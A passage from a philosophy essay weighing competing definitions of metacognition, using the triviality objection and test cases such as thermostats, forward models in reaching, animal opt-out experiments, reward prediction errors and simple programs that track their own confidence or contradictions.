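Arm movements are a harder case for the self-evaluation view, because the part that evaluates is separate from the part that acts. Langland-Hassan cites Wolpert, Miall and Kawato for the idea that the basic mechanisms of action work by unconscious prediction and comparison.

Suppose a woman reaches for a cup, and her hand moves at 50 centimetres a second. If signals from her eyes and arm take a tenth of a second to arrive and have an effect, her hand has moved 5 centimetres in the meantime. A nervous system that waited for these signals would always correct too late. On this theory, it therefore uses a forward model, a mechanism that takes a copy of the command to the muscles and immediately predicts where the hand will be and what the senses should report. When the feedback arrives, the nervous system compares it with the prediction for that moment. If the hand was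 2 centimetres further left than predicted, the rest of the movement shifts to the right. The error also changes the model, so if a heavy sleeve was dragging on her arm, her next reach allows for it.

Each step has a counterpart in Proust's account of the man searching for a surname. His brain compares the search with what it has learned to expect, then revises the expectation. Langland-Hassan remarks that such control processes may seem to occur throughout cognition and to have no particular connection to awareness of one's own mind. If the loop makes the man's search metacognitive, the woman's reach should count as metacognitive too.

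Requiring one subsystem to evaluate another does not exclude this case, since the forward model is distinct from the process that issues the commands. Planning a reach involves estimating a position, making a prediction and learning from errors, so a defender cannot easily dismiss the case by denying that it is cognitive. It is hard to see why judging the width of a box would be cognitive but judging the position of one's own hand would not.

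### Proust's conditions

Proust replied in 2019 that a forward model is not sufficient to make an evaluation metacognitive. In effect, she accepts the argument's conclusion but denies that it applies to her view, because her 2019 definition, unlike the one in her book, refers to an individual who controls and monitors his or her own cognitive activity. She draws two conditions from that wording and adds a third about feelings. She had earlier proposed another about function.

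The person, and not merely some part of her nervous system, has to exercise the control. Proust calls the combining of the senses "altogether subpersonal". It makes perception quick and uses few resources, whereas metacognition uses resources to improve efficiency and tends to begin when the agent meets an unexpected difficulty.

The activity must also have an informational goal, as remembering, learning and problem solving do. Proust notes that bodily movement comes with many conscious feelings, some much like metacognitive ones, such as the pleasure of doing something fluently. But people generally do not move to find something out, though she excludes dancers and actors from this claim because they need to assess their own accuracy. Someone about to jump asks "can I jump?", not "do I know enough of the situation to jump?"

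Next, the unconscious cues must produce conscious feelings that the agent can use or disregard in choosing what to do, rather than drive the decision blindly. In *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, Proust (2015) describes how a person's background beliefs can override a metacognitive feeling and control her action, although they cannot wholly suppress the feeling. For example, a student who has learned that she is always overconfident about vocabulary may study for another half hour while still feeling that she knows every word.

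In *Metacognition and metarepresentation*, Proust (2007) requires that the system have the intrinsic function of affecting itself. This condition about function is part of her explanation of how a mental process can turn back on itself.

### Four cases, one condition at a time

Proust intends her conditions to apply together, but applying them separately to the four test cases shows what each contributes.

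| Condition | Student who stops when she feels she knows the words | Thermostat | Arm movement corrected in flight | Program that withholds answers below 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring and control are coupled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The person exercises the control | Yes | No | No | No, unless the whole program counts as an agent |
| The activity has an informational goal | Yes | No | No, the goal is the cup | Yes |
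| Conscious feelings, which the agent may follow or ignore, guide the control | Yes | No | No | No |
| The system has the intrinsic function of affecting itself | Yes | No, its function is to heat a room | Yes | Only if a designer can give it such a function |

Coupling excludes none of the four. It does exclude Nelson and Narens's spy, who learns everything but can change nothing, and the student who moves on to the next word whenever a timer rings. So it separates evaluation that guides thinking from evaluation that doesn't. But the triviality objection is about separating metacognition from lower forms of regulation, and that is left entirely to the added conditions.

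The condition about function does little to exclude the trivial cases. The motor system has the function of correcting itself, which it acquired through evolution and learning, as the mechanisms of memory acquired theirs. The thermostat fails the condition because it acts on a room, but the whole heating system, including the boiler, can be described as switching itself on and off. If "intrinsic" rules out functions that come from a manufacturer, the heating system and the program both fail, but only because of their origin. A program with exactly the same code would pass if it had evolved.

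Requiring an informational goal looks more principled, because metacognition is supposed to concern cognition. The condition also excludes a case that the others let through. A walker at the edge of a stream feels unsure that she can jump it. Her feeling is conscious, she can follow it or ignore it, and she herself decides. It also predicts her own success. But success here means landing on the far bank, which is not an informational goal, so under this condition her feeling is not metacognitive.

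Yet some movements do have informational goals. When a reader's eyes jump to the next word and fall slightly short, a second, smaller jump often brings them onto it, and she notices neither the error nor the correction. The purpose of both jumps is to see the word. Likewise, the nervous system combines sight and touch to find out how wide the box is. If an informational goal were enough, these processes would qualify, and so would the program. Proust therefore also has to require that the person be in control.

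It is less clear what that requirement means. Reaching for a cup is something a person does, while the correction to her hand's path during the reach happens in her nervous system. These examples are easy to sort, but a defender needs a reason for sorting them that way. Proust's reason is that metacognitive cues reach the person as conscious feelings. Proust's condition about the person thus depends on her condition about consciousness, which has to exclude the eye movements, the robot's box and the program almost by itself.

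The account then depends heavily on consciousness, which was its least settled part. Proust accepts that some control of thinking is unconscious. Suppose two people search for the same name. Each search slows down, the same kind of signal registers this, and each search stops after ten seconds. One person felt the search fail and decided to give up, while the other found herself thinking about something else. By the 2019 conditions, only the first exercised metacognition. This may well be the right verdict, but coupling does not explain it, since it was present in both searches.

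### Comstock on consciousness

Proust includes consciousness because of what she thinks feelings do. Comstock goes further and claims that metacognition is conscious by definition. He takes metacognition to be thinking about one's own thoughts, and asks how he could think about himself thinking without being conscious of who is doing the thinking. He says that anyone who believes in unconscious metacognition should provide an analysis of how it might come about.

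He supports this with examples. Metacognition feels calm in religious reflection, maddening when a college friend's name is on the tip of one's tongue, and mildly unsettling when one has to say whether a screen of dots is dense or sparse. These cases share no single feeling, but metacognition always involves some feeling, and people do not metacognize in their sleep or under general anaesthesia.

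Comstock thinks researchers use the word "metacognition" too broadly. Many now call an unconscious process metacognitive if it supports conscious metacognition, by analogy with the hidden mechanisms that support working memory, reading or arithmetic. He would prefer to call research on "implicit metacognition" research on cognition. Some writers describe a supra-personal metacognition, in which people coordinate their actions by exchanging information about their states of mind, and he asks why that should not just be called communication. He likewise compares Carruthers's gatekeeper to the metal strips in a thermostat, which does not become conscious of the temperature, though someone who watches its display may.

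These complaints explain why a consciousness condition is attractive. It limits the word "metacognition" in a way that ordinary speakers would recognise, and it rightly excludes the thermostat. Comstock's argument for the condition is weaker. People do not do long division under anaesthesia either, but that does not make consciousness part of what division is. His rhetorical question also assumes that metacognition involves a thought about oneself, since he says that it requires a particularly sophisticated form of consciousness, consciousness of self. On the self-evaluation view, a monkey can evaluate its memory without any such thought, so a defender of that view who borrowed Comstock's argument would also have to accept a premise that belongs to the metarepresentation view.

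### Is the condition circular?

A defender of the self-evaluation view may want procedural metacognition to be a minimal form of self-awareness that animals and infants can have before they have any idea of a mind. If she then defines it by conscious feelings, she may be assuming the self-awareness she set out to explain.

Whether she is depends on the kind of consciousness she requires. Comstock and Bauer (2018), in *Getting It Together*, borrow several distinctions from the philosopher Michael Tye. Introspective consciousness is awareness of one's own perceptions, as when a person sees a truck and is aware of seeing it. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Comstock and Bauer treat introspective consciousness as metacognitive, so a definition of metacognition that required it would be circular. They think an animal could have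 some other kind of consciousness without metacognition, so requiring phenomenal consciousness would not be circular.

Proust's account of the origin of consciousness fits phenomenal consciousness. She accepts an evolutionary story in which the first conscious states were feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain, which helped animals predict and respond to threats to their bodies' balance. She also separates the "I" in having an experience from the "me" in thinking about oneself, and traces both to signals from the heart and gut. She cites findings that the brain's responses to heartbeats vary in one region with how far a spontaneous thought involves the thinker as its subject, and in another with explicit thoughts about oneself. None of this presupposes metacognition, so she avoids the circularity.

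But avoiding the objection changes what defenders of the view can claim. If a thirsty animal already has basic subjectivity, then a metacognitive feeling does not introduce self-awareness. It is a late form of something much older, and it differs from thirst because it responds to how a cognitive task is going. Proust seems willing to accept this, since she writes that metacognitive sensitivity in infants and animals *exemplifies* basic consciousness.

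A second kind of circularity concerns evidence. Rats cannot report whether their confidence feels like anything. Proust gives three reasons for thinking that animals have conscious metacognitive feelings: they perform much as people do, they combine confidence with expected rewards, which she thinks requires a common currency of feeling, and they use similar brain structures. The first two rely on the performance that the consciousness condition is supposed to help classify. A sceptic who suspects that the rat's confidence signal works like a forward model will not accept that the rat feels it merely because the signal guides the rat well. The brain similarity is independent evidence, but it is better evidence that rats have the same kind of signal than that they feel it.

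### Following or ignoring a signal

A defender could appeal less to consciousness and more to the freedom to follow or ignore a signal. The mechanism in the man's nervous system uses the reliability of his eyes only to set how much it relies on them. If someone tells him that his glasses distort widths, he can decide not to trust his impression of the box, but that decision does not reset the weights that produced the impression. By contrast, a feeling that he does not know a name can lead him to keep trying, ask somebody or let the matter drop, and he can weigh it against other concerns, such as embarrassment or a train he has to catch.

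Comstock and Bauer describe a notion of consciousness, taken from the philosopher Ned Block, that fits this difference. Information is access-conscious if it is available to guide reasoning and behaviour, whether or not it feels like anything. Unlike feeling, availability can be tested. Proust reports an experiment by Zakrzewski and colleagues in which monkeys classified screens of dots as sparse or dense and collected tokens for correct answers. They lost all their tokens if they made a single error. On any trial a monkey could first cash in its tokens, which caused an unpleasant delay, but it still had to classify the screen afterwards. The monkeys very often cashed in when they were uncertain. Cashing in did not let them escape the hard screen, so an aversion to hard screens cannot explain it.

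In another experiment that Proust describes, by Beran and colleagues, chimpanzees matched images on a computer, and a correct answer delivered food to a dispenser some distance away. A sound announced the food, but an animal that waited for the sound had to make much more effort to reach the food in time. The chimpanzees set off earlier when they were more likely to have been right. The same sort of uncertainty that makes an animal decline a question can therefore also make it protect its savings or stay where it is. We can see that uncertainty has these several uses without knowing what it feels like. On Carruthers's account, the animals could be weighing how likely the food is. The experiments do not rule that out, but they bear on whether the signal is more than an automatic correction.

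This version excludes the thermostat, the corrected reach and the combining of sight and touch, because in each the signal has one fixed effect. It also excludes the current program, which uses a single line of code to withhold any answer with confidence below 0.7. But suppose a programmer passes the confidence number to a planner that can answer, withhold, look the question up or ask the user to rephrase it. The planner weighs the number against how serious an error would be and how much time is available, and it may disregard the number on topics where it has often been misleading. The program now meets the condition about following or ignoring a signal, and it doesn't have to feel anything to do so. A defender can accept that the program has metacognition, in which case a modest amount of engineering is enough to produce it. Or she can require feeling after all, but then she needs evidence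 of feeling in the rats and monkeys too.

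## The triviality objection to the metarepresentation view

The metarepresentation view doesn't count a thermostat as metacognitive, because a thermostat has no thoughts about thoughts. But a critic can still object that the view counts too much as metacognition if some very simple systems represent their own representations. Whether they do depends on what such representing requires. On a strong version of the view, it requires concepts of mental states, such as believing and forgetting. On a weak version, a creature can represent its own states without those concepts.

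### Requiring concepts of mental states

The strong version gives quick verdicts on the test cases. The student who stops studying because she thinks "I know these now" has metacognition, because she applies the concept of knowing to herself. The thermostat doesn't, because it has no concepts. The mechanism that corrects a reaching arm has no concepts either, although the woman who is reaching does. The program that withholds answers below 0.7 lacks metacognition because it only compares two numbers. The walker who wonders whether she can jump a stream isn't engaged in metacognition, because she is thinking about her legs, not her mind. None of these verdicts depends on consciousness.

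The strong version also excludes infants and most animals. Langland-Hassan notes that the animals that decline hard questions otherwise seem to lack concepts of mental states, since they fail false-belief tests. Children pass these tests at around four or five, and before seven or eight they often cannot identify what they were just thinking. The 18-month-old infants who asked for help after pointing correctly, and reached for the other box after pointing wrongly, would therefore have no metacognition, however well their persistence tracked their accuracy.

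The exclusion may be only partial, since a creature could understand seeing or wanting before it understood false belief. Apes seem to understand some of what others see and are trying to do. Carruthers holds that people know their own minds through mindreading, so on his theory such an ape might represent a few of its own states. A definition that leaves out infants isn't trivial, though it may be too narrow.

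The strong version excludes cases solely by requiring concepts. It leaves out the thermostat, whose monitoring and control are coupled, and includes the woman with a brain injury, who has lost that coupling. Adding or removing the coupling never changes the verdict, so a defender can't claim that a monitoring-and-control requirement excludes anything. Proust's account has a similar problem, because its consciousness requirement rules out most of the cases it excludes. The strong version has the practical advantage of being easier to test, since psychologists have some idea how to test for a concept of belief, while nobody knows how to test whether a rat's confidence feels like anything.

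### A program that records its own contradictions

The strong version still needs an account of what having a concept of a mental state involves, and some reasoning programs make that account hard to give. The computer scientists who defend the X and Y definition also build programs that can detect contradictions among their own stored statements. For example, a program that has stored "the bridge is open" can detect a contradiction when it receives a report that the bridge is not open.

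In ordinary logic, a contradiction like this ruins everything. From "the bridge is open" the program may derive "the bridge is open or the moon is made of cheese". Since it also holds that the bridge is not open, it may then conclude that the moon is made of cheese. It could derive any other statement in the same way. To prevent this, the program has a rule that looks for a statement P stored alongside its negation, ¬P. When the rule finds such a pair at time *t*, the program adds an entry to its store:

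Contra(P, ¬P, *t*)

The entry records that the store contained this contradiction at that time. The program can reason with the entry as with any other statement, and the simplest response is to stop using P and ¬P in further deductions.

The program's builders call the entry a metarepresentation of the state of the store, and they claim that the process is metacognitive even in Carruthers's restricted sense. They have a case, because the entry is an explicit statement about two of the program's own representations rather than a quantity that rises and falls with the progress of a search. The program could combine the entry with other information, such as which source sent each report, and conclude that one of the sources is unreliable. All this takes a search rule and one new symbol. If the strong version requires nothing more, a competent programmer could produce metacognition with very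 little work.

A defender might reply that the entry is about representations but not about what they represent. *Metarepresentations in an Evolutionary Perspective* gives "Bill had a thought" as an example of a statement about a representation, and argues that the human capacity worth explaining is the capacity to represent the content of representations. The program can find contradictions by shape alone, by looking for two strings that differ only in a negation sign, so it would make the same kind of entry for two strings of nonsense. This reply is weaker than it looks because the entry, unlike "Bill had a thought", includes the statements themselves and so specifies which contents conflict. Also, every rule in the program works on shapes, so if that kept the entry from being about contents, it would equally keep "the bridge is open" from being about a bridge.

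A more promising reply is to deny that the program represents its statements *as* representations. *The rise of the metamind* uses television to explain the difference. A viewer may see only changing patches of colour, or she may follow the characters and events that the patches depict. She may also appreciate that this is just television, perhaps a badly acted soap opera. In this last case alone, she represents the picture as a representation, which can show a murder when nobody has died. The program pairs P with ¬P and stops using both, but it need not understand that a stored statement could be false. It also does not represent itself as believing anything. A programmer could rename the store "my beliefs" and have the program write "I believe P", but the new label would not change what the program can do.

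The label would fit better if the program could also vary the person, the attitude and the content of such a thought, as people can. Suppose the programmer adds a table with a column for each. The program now records that the bridge is closed and that Ana believes it is open, and it predicts that Ana will drive to the bridge. It would pass a simple false-belief test. The programmer could go on to add forgetting, guessing and wishful thinking, but no single added line of code would obviously supply the concept of belief.

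A defender does best to accept this. If having the concept of belief consists in having many connected abilities, it can come in degrees. The program that only records contradictions has almost none of these abilities, and the program with the table has a few. A system that could explain what people do by what they believe, want and have forgotten, in situations its builders had not foreseen, would have most of them and would be hard to build. So the strong version escapes triviality, but it blurs the boundary between having the concept and lacking it. On this answer, metacognition is demanding because a thinker must understand a wide range of things about minds, and applying that understanding to oneself adds little to the difficulty.

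A defender could also insist that none of the program's symbols mean anything, but that would apply to "bridge" as much as to "believes", and the program would have no cognition at all. Proust could say the same about the program that withholds its answers, so this reply would remove an awkward case for each view and favour neither.

### Reward prediction errors

A defender of the metarepresentation view who wants to include animals and infants will prefer the weak version, which doesn't require the concepts. Carruthers and Williams allow this in principle, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea has argued that brains contain representations of the required kind. His example is the reward prediction error, a signal that an animal uses to learn how much reward to expect.

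In the standard theory, an animal assigns a value to each state it can be in, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* gives the error at time *t* as

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here rₜ is the reward the animal has just received, Vₜ₊₁ is the value of the next state and Vₜ is the value of the current one. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Suppose the reward is 1, the next value is 0 and the current value is 0.8. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the animal expected too little. It then corrects its estimate by adding a fraction α of the error:

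Vₜ ← Vₜ + αδₜ

If α is 0.5, the estimate rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The next time the animal gets the same reward, the error is only 0.1.

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that certain neurons in the midbrains of monkeys, which release dopamine, behave as this formula predicts. A monkey learned that a signal such as a light came about a second before a squirt of juice. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1 for simplicity, the formula gives these errors:

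| Event | Reward | Next value | Current value | Error | Activity of the neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juice comes without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Rises |
| The light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Rises |
| Juice follows the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice follows the light | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Falls |

The neurons respond to a light that is not rewarding in itself, but not to juice that the monkey fully expects, so they do not simply register reward.

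Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that a reward prediction error signal represents something about another representation. He treats a state as a metarepresentation if the conditions under which it is correct concern the content of another representation, which he takes to be a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post that takes its title from Shea's paper, illustrates this with a price tag. Someone who remarks that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is talking about a representation but not its content, whereas someone who remarks that the price is lower than last week is talking about the content, and so is metarepresenting.

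On Shea's account, a prediction error of 0.2 has two contents. It represents that the animal's estimate of the reward is 0.2 lower than the current feedback, and it instructs the learning system to raise the estimate in proportion. The signal is accurate only if the estimate is in fact that much lower, so its accuracy depends on the content of the estimate, as Shea's condition requires. The animal needs no concept of an estimate. Since researchers have found such signals in people, other primates, rodents and perhaps insects, metarepresentation would be far more widespread than most people suppose.

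A critic could reinterpret the signal as being about the world, perhaps representing only that this reward was better than usual. But suppose a lever always gives a reward of 1, and a rat that is still learning expects 0.8, so the signal is 0.2. The reward was no better than usual, so the signal would be false on the critic's reading, even though it moves the rat's estimate toward the truth. On Shea's interpretation, the signal accurately represents that the estimate is too low. This is a good reason to prefer Shea's interpretation, provided that the estimate and the signal are representations at all.

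*Predictive processing and the representation wars* rejects that assumption for related signals, the predictions and errors in predictive processing. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and corrects the errors. The paper argues that these signals concern only conditions close to them in the causal chain, and that one can explain what they do without calling them representations. A theory that derives a representation's content from its function cannot show that they are representations, because it applies only to things that already count as representations.

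The argument does not transfer easily to dopamine. As *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* points out, Shea discusses signals that researchers have discovered in the brain, whereas the layered predictions of predictive processing are still hypothetical. In Shea's case, a single number estimates the reward for an action, and the error signal indicates that the number is inaccurate. An estimate of juice that has not yet arrived is hard to describe as being only about nearby conditions.

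### Swatting a fly

If Shea is right, the weak version faces a problem. Langland-Hassan argues that if nonconceptually representing the content of one's own mental state is enough for metacognition, then metacognition occurs wherever one cognitive process has the function of controlling, monitoring or calibrating another. Bodily movement depends on such processes, so he concludes that "fly-swatting and jump-roping become metacognitive events."

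One step in this argument is too quick, because a process can control or monitor another without representing its content, as Carruthers says executive processes do. Shea likewise denies that his considerations apply to every circuit that compares two signals, or to the combining of cues such as sight and touch. A defender of the weak version can therefore reject the general claim and assess each mechanism separately.

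The fly-swatter is still a problem. Suppose the man's forward model, which predicts where his moving hand should be, puts it 30 centimetres from his shoulder, and his senses put it at 32. The error is 32 − 30 = 2, which has the same form as 1 − 0.8. If his nervous system used this number only to steer his hand, one could say that it represented the hand as having gone 2 centimetres too far. But his nervous system also uses the number to correct the forward model, so that the next swat is better. In that role, the number is accurate because the prediction was 2 centimetres short. The reasoning for calling the dopamine signal a metarepresentation therefore applies here too.

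A defender could answer that an estimate of reward is a cognitive state because it helps an animal choose what to do, while a prediction about a hand only helps control a movement. This would exclude the swat but not the dopamine signal. An insect that used errors in its reward estimates to learn which flowers were worth visiting would then have metacognition.

Simple machines also pose a problem. The old thermostat does not, because it makes no predictions and so has none to correct. But imagine a heating controller that learns how early to switch on. It predicts that the room will take 30 minutes to warm up, and the room takes 40. The controller records an error of 10, adds a fifth of that to its estimate, and allows 32 minutes the next day. If the 30 represents how long the room takes to warm, then by Shea's condition the 10 represents that this estimate was too low. One can deny that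 the 30 represents anything, but then one needs a theory of representation that excludes the controller and still includes the rat. Otherwise the weak version applies to systems hardly more complicated than the thermostat.

This need not be a problem for Shea. His thesis is that certain signals are metarepresentations, and he can accept that metarepresentation is common without calling every instance metacognition. The weak version cannot separate the two, because it defines metacognition as the representation of one's own mental states. Its defenders could restrict the definition to representations of thinking. The signal of mental effort, which Carruthers and Williams accept as a case in animals, would then qualify, and an estimate of the reward for pressing a lever perhaps would not. But a program that tracks its own memory use and puts off a task when use is high would also qualify, so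 the restriction needs a further condition. The obvious candidates are concepts and conscious feeling. Requiring concepts would turn the weak version into the strong one, and conscious feeling is hard to establish in a rat, which is the same difficulty Proust faced.

### Whether evidence can narrow the concept

Since the metarepresentation view treats control as evidence of metacognition, a defender may hope to exclude the simple cases by setting a high standard of evidence. She could attribute metacognition only to subjects whose behaviour meets all of Hampton's conditions for opt-out experiments. This would exclude the heating controller and the fly-swatting arm, which never decline a test, and leave people, some monkeys and perhaps a few other species.

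But a requirement of this kind governs when observers may attribute metacognition, not what metacognition is. If astronomers insist on three sightings before announcing a comet, they will announce fewer comets, but there will be just as many in the sky. Likewise, if representing one's own errors is enough for metacognition, the heating controller has it, whether or not its behaviour justifies saying so. Observers also do not have to rely on behaviour. An engineer can read the controller's code and see the estimate, the error and the correction, which is better evidence about its inner workings than anybody has about a monkey's. A strict standard of evidence therefore cannot make a notion of metacognition less trivial.

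The metarepresentation view leaves control out of its definition of metacognition, so control can't help limit what counts as metacognitive. A requirement that monitoring be coupled to control would at least have excluded Nelson and Narens's spy.

The best answer is to grant all this and deny that the view needs the help. On the strong version, a system is metacognitive only if it uses concepts of mental states, so coupling monitoring to control doesn't make a thermostat or a reaching arm metacognitive. The triviality objection then shows only that control behaviour, used as a test for metacognition, gives false positives. If many systems without metarepresentation monitor and control themselves, control behaviour is weak evidence of metarepresentation, and the objection supports Carruthers's caution about opt-out experiments. This answer works only for the strong version, because on the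 weak version the controller is a true positive.

Evidence can also help to settle which property a word stands for. Before chemists knew about hydrogen ions, people recognised acids by their sour taste and their effect on plant dyes, and chemists later worked out what those samples had in common. Psychologists might similarly take metacognition to be whatever explains the clearest cases, but the result would depend on which cases they began with. Starting from people's reports of their own confidence would probably lead them to something that involves concepts, while including monkeys that decline tests might lead them to something closer to Proust's procedural kind. Nicholson and colleagues found that performance on the two sorts of task was almost unrelated, so there may be no single property behind both.

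The comparison with comets also assumes that what a state represents doesn't depend on how the system uses it. Suppose the reasoning program kept recording its contradictions, but no rule ever read the entries, and it drew conclusions from P and ¬P as before. If a state's content depends partly on its use, I doubt those entries would still be about contradictions, and control would be more than a sign of metarepresentation.

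## Views that combine control and representation

Some psychologists and philosophers propose definitions of metacognition that require both control and the representation of one's own thinking. Others think that a state represents a creature's own thinking partly because of what the state controls, which would explain why a record that no rule ever uses seems to be about nothing. Langland-Hassan accepts that an animal can decline hard questions without thinking about its own mind, but argues that people know their own minds partly through this skill.

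### Control that uses a representation of thinking

Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, argue that a common reading of "cognition about cognition" is too broad. It includes any process that receives information from another cognitive process and influences it, which makes every kind of cognitive control metacognitive. They define metacognition more narrowly as control that uses a metacognitive representation, meaning a representation of some property of a cognitive process.

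Much control doesn't use a representation of a cognitive process. A woman saving for a holiday may stop herself buying a coat because she represents the coat, its price and her goal, none of which is a cognitive process. Suppose she plays a game in which she must press the left or right button to match the direction of an arrow, and the word "left" appears above an arrow pointing right. If her brain registers that two incompatible responses are active and slows her down, it represents something about its own processing, and the control is metacognitive.

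Shea and colleagues' main example is a group of neurons whose average firing rate represents how long a line looks. The variation in firing across the group shows how much the neurons agree, so it carries information about how reliable that impression is. If the brain uses this information to set how much the impression influences everything else, Shea and colleagues count the variation as a metacognitive representation. The man who judges the width of a box by sight and touch would then have a metacognitive representation, as long as his nervous system uses information about how reliable his eyes are. Nagel's description makes that doubtful, since a noisier visual signal may have less effect without his nervous system using any such information.

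Shea's own work on reward prediction errors excludes the combining of sight and touch because he was looking for signals about the content of another representation, and reliability is not part of content. "The box is 50 millimetres wide" has the same content in good light and in bad. The 2014 definition covers representations of any property of a cognitive process, including the speed and coherence of a memory search. Proust denies that metacognitive feelings are metarepresentations because they don't represent the content of a thought, but she could accept that they are metacognitive representations in this looser sense.

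Shea and colleagues distinguish two forms of metacognition, using psychology's familiar division between system 1 and system 2. System 1 processes are fast, run in parallel and need not be conscious. System 2 is slow, handles one problem at a time and relies on a limited working memory, and its representations are typically conscious. Examples of system 1 metacognition include people slowing down after errors they don't know they have made, and a neurological patient who adapted to the difficulty of a task although she had no conscious experience of effort. Shea and colleagues also place opting out and betting by monkeys and rats in system 1, and think simple reinforcement learning could produce them.

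If unconscious metacognition does so much, it is puzzling that people also have the conscious kind. One proposed answer is that conscious metacognition serves to coordinate people. A person's brain can learn to use signals about its own reliability but has no access to the signals in a partner's brain, so the two people have to put some of this information into words.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben have to agree which of two flashes was brighter. Ana's impression favours the first flash by 1 unit, and her impressions typically vary by 1 unit. Ben's favours the second by 2 units, but his vary by 4. If they add their impressions, they get 1 − 2 = −1 and choose the second flash. If each first divides by their own variability, Ana contributes 1 and Ben −0.5, so the total is 0.5 and they choose the first. In experiments, pairs communicate something like this adjusted score, and they decide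 better together when they share it.

People also have to learn what such reports mean. For example, a team has to work out whether a member's doubt is a reason to try again or to give her opinion less weight. People also teach each other what to do when thinking fails. Someone who runs out of animals to name can learn from others to try farm animals, then pets.

Shea and colleagues suggest, more boldly, that conscious metacognition evolved to let people share their confidence with each other, and that people only later came to use it on their own. They admit that the evidence is limited. The experiments with pairs show that sharing confidence is useful, but not that the ability exists for that reason.

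The proposal does help with monitoring that guides none of the thinker's own thoughts. The woman whose brain injury stops her thoughts about her memory from affecting her studying can still tell her husband that she has forgotten a name, and he can look it up. Her report then helps control something they are doing together. This is communication, as Comstock would say, but it can also tell the listener how far to rely on the speaker. A hunter who says "I saw a rabbit" tells his companion about the field, and if he adds "I only caught a glimpse," he also tells him how far to rely on his eyes.

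The student who stops studying when she feels she knows the words clearly meets the definition, and if she tells a friend she is ready, the friend can use her feeling too. The thermostat fails because room temperature isn't a property of a cognitive process. The reaching arm is a less clear case, because the error that corrects the forward model indicates how reliable the model's prediction was. Shea and colleagues name prediction errors as a central source of metacognitive representations, so they would probably have to accept that an ordinary reach involves some system 1 metacognition. The program qualifies if its number represents how reliable the answer is, but not if it represents the chance of rain.

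Proust would find this too broad, because her conditions require a person, not part of a nervous system, to exercise the control. Carruthers would object that system 1 metacognition is just executive control, since a signal can affect a process without representing it. Shea partly answers this objection in a paper on inference. He agrees that procedural metacognition requires no concept of memory or belief, but says it is more than first-order because the feeling is about the process that produces it. Carruthers disputes that the feeling is about the process, so the definition depends on a theory of what makes a signal about one thing rather than another.

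Shea and colleagues also propose a test for system 2 metacognition in animals. Suppose a monkey has learned to bet high when it is confident. The experimenters then reverse the rule and reward high bets after choices that were probably wrong. An animal whose confidence automatically triggers a high bet should struggle, while one that can learn what its confidence means should adapt. But they also hold that system 1 learning can use signals about reliability like any other cue, so a monkey could learn the reversed rule by ordinary reinforcement. Success would be stronger evidence of system 2 metacognition if it were disrupted by a second task that occupied working memory.

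### What a state guides

Michael Anderson and Don Perlis, who build the programs that record their own contradictions, defend the X and Y definition. In *What puts the “meta” in metacognition?* (2009), a reply to Carruthers, they argue that he interprets the word "about" too strictly. A representation can be about another representation without belonging to a higher level or a different language. For example, "This sentence has five words" is about itself. They suspect that the contrary assumption comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who arranged languages in a hierarchy to avoid technical difficulties in formal logic. On their account, a monitoring and control process represents a cognitive process if and only if it allows the system to guide its actions with respect to that process.

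This view applies a general theory of representation to metacognition. According to Rosenberg and Anderson's *A Brief Introduction to the Guidance Theory of Representation* (2004), an internal state represents a thing, for a subject in given circumstances, if and only if the subject standardly uses the state to guide its actions towards that thing. Cognitive processes can also be actions. In their example, a computer reads a string of characters from its disk to determine where to send a document. The string represents the printer because of how the computer uses it, and would do so even if a random number generator had happened to produce the right string.

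Anderson, in *Representation, evolution, and embodiment*, contrasts this with theories on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. He imagines a frog with one pattern of brain activity for gnats and another for moths. If the frog strikes at both in the same way, both patterns mean "gnat or moth" to it. If it uses neither pattern, they represent nothing for the frog, although a biologist could use them to detect gnats.

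Suppose a signal in a man's brain varied with the progress of a memory search, but nothing in him responded to it. The signal would carry information about the search, but on the guidance account it would not represent the search until it made him continue or stop. On this account, control is part of what makes the signal a metarepresentation, so a defender of the metarepresentation view cannot treat control as merely evidence of metacognition. The two views would also agree about the animal whose search stops when a signal of poor progress arrives, because the signal represents the search by regulating it.

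Other theories also make content depend on use or purpose. Ruth Millikan holds that a state represents what it does because of how the system would operate if it worked as natural selection shaped it to. A damaged animal's signal could then still represent a search that it no longer affects. For Rosenberg and Anderson, content depends on how the subject actually uses the state, so the damaged animal's signal would lose its content. But the student's new duplicate, which has no history, could represent its own learning as well as she does. Proust could use their view to avoid the problem that duplicates pose for the functional version of her requirement.

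Conceptual role theories derive the content of a thought from the inferences a person makes with it. If one of them is correct, "I have forgotten her surname" must play some role in the man's thinking, but it might lead him to apologise without regulating his memory. So the general idea that use fixes content supports a weaker conclusion than the self-evaluation view needs. Even on the guidance account, the woman with the brain injury still represents her memory if she uses her thoughts about it to decide what to tell her doctor. The account rules out only the case where her thoughts about her memory guide no action with respect to it.

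Rosenberg and Anderson explain errors in representation by the failure of action. A student who wrongly feels that she knows the words stops studying and so fails the test. But if she wrongly feels that she doesn't know them, she studies for another hour and passes, so it is hard to say which action failed. Rosenberg and Anderson could reply that she also meant not to waste an evening. That seems a roundabout way to explain why her feeling was inaccurate, and underconfidence is half of what researchers measure when they study calibration. In *Guidance, Selection, and Representation* (2009), Roberts argues that the guidance theory fails to explain an important category of perceptual misrepresentation, and that theorists should base content on the selection of actions instead of their guidance. *Affordances and intentionality* defends the theory against his criticisms.

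The student is again a straightforward case. Her feeling guides whether she goes on learning, so it represents her learning. The strip in a thermostat guides a switch that affects a room, so at most it represents the room. It may not represent even the room, since Rosenberg and Anderson say that a plant turning towards the light pursues a goal without having representations.

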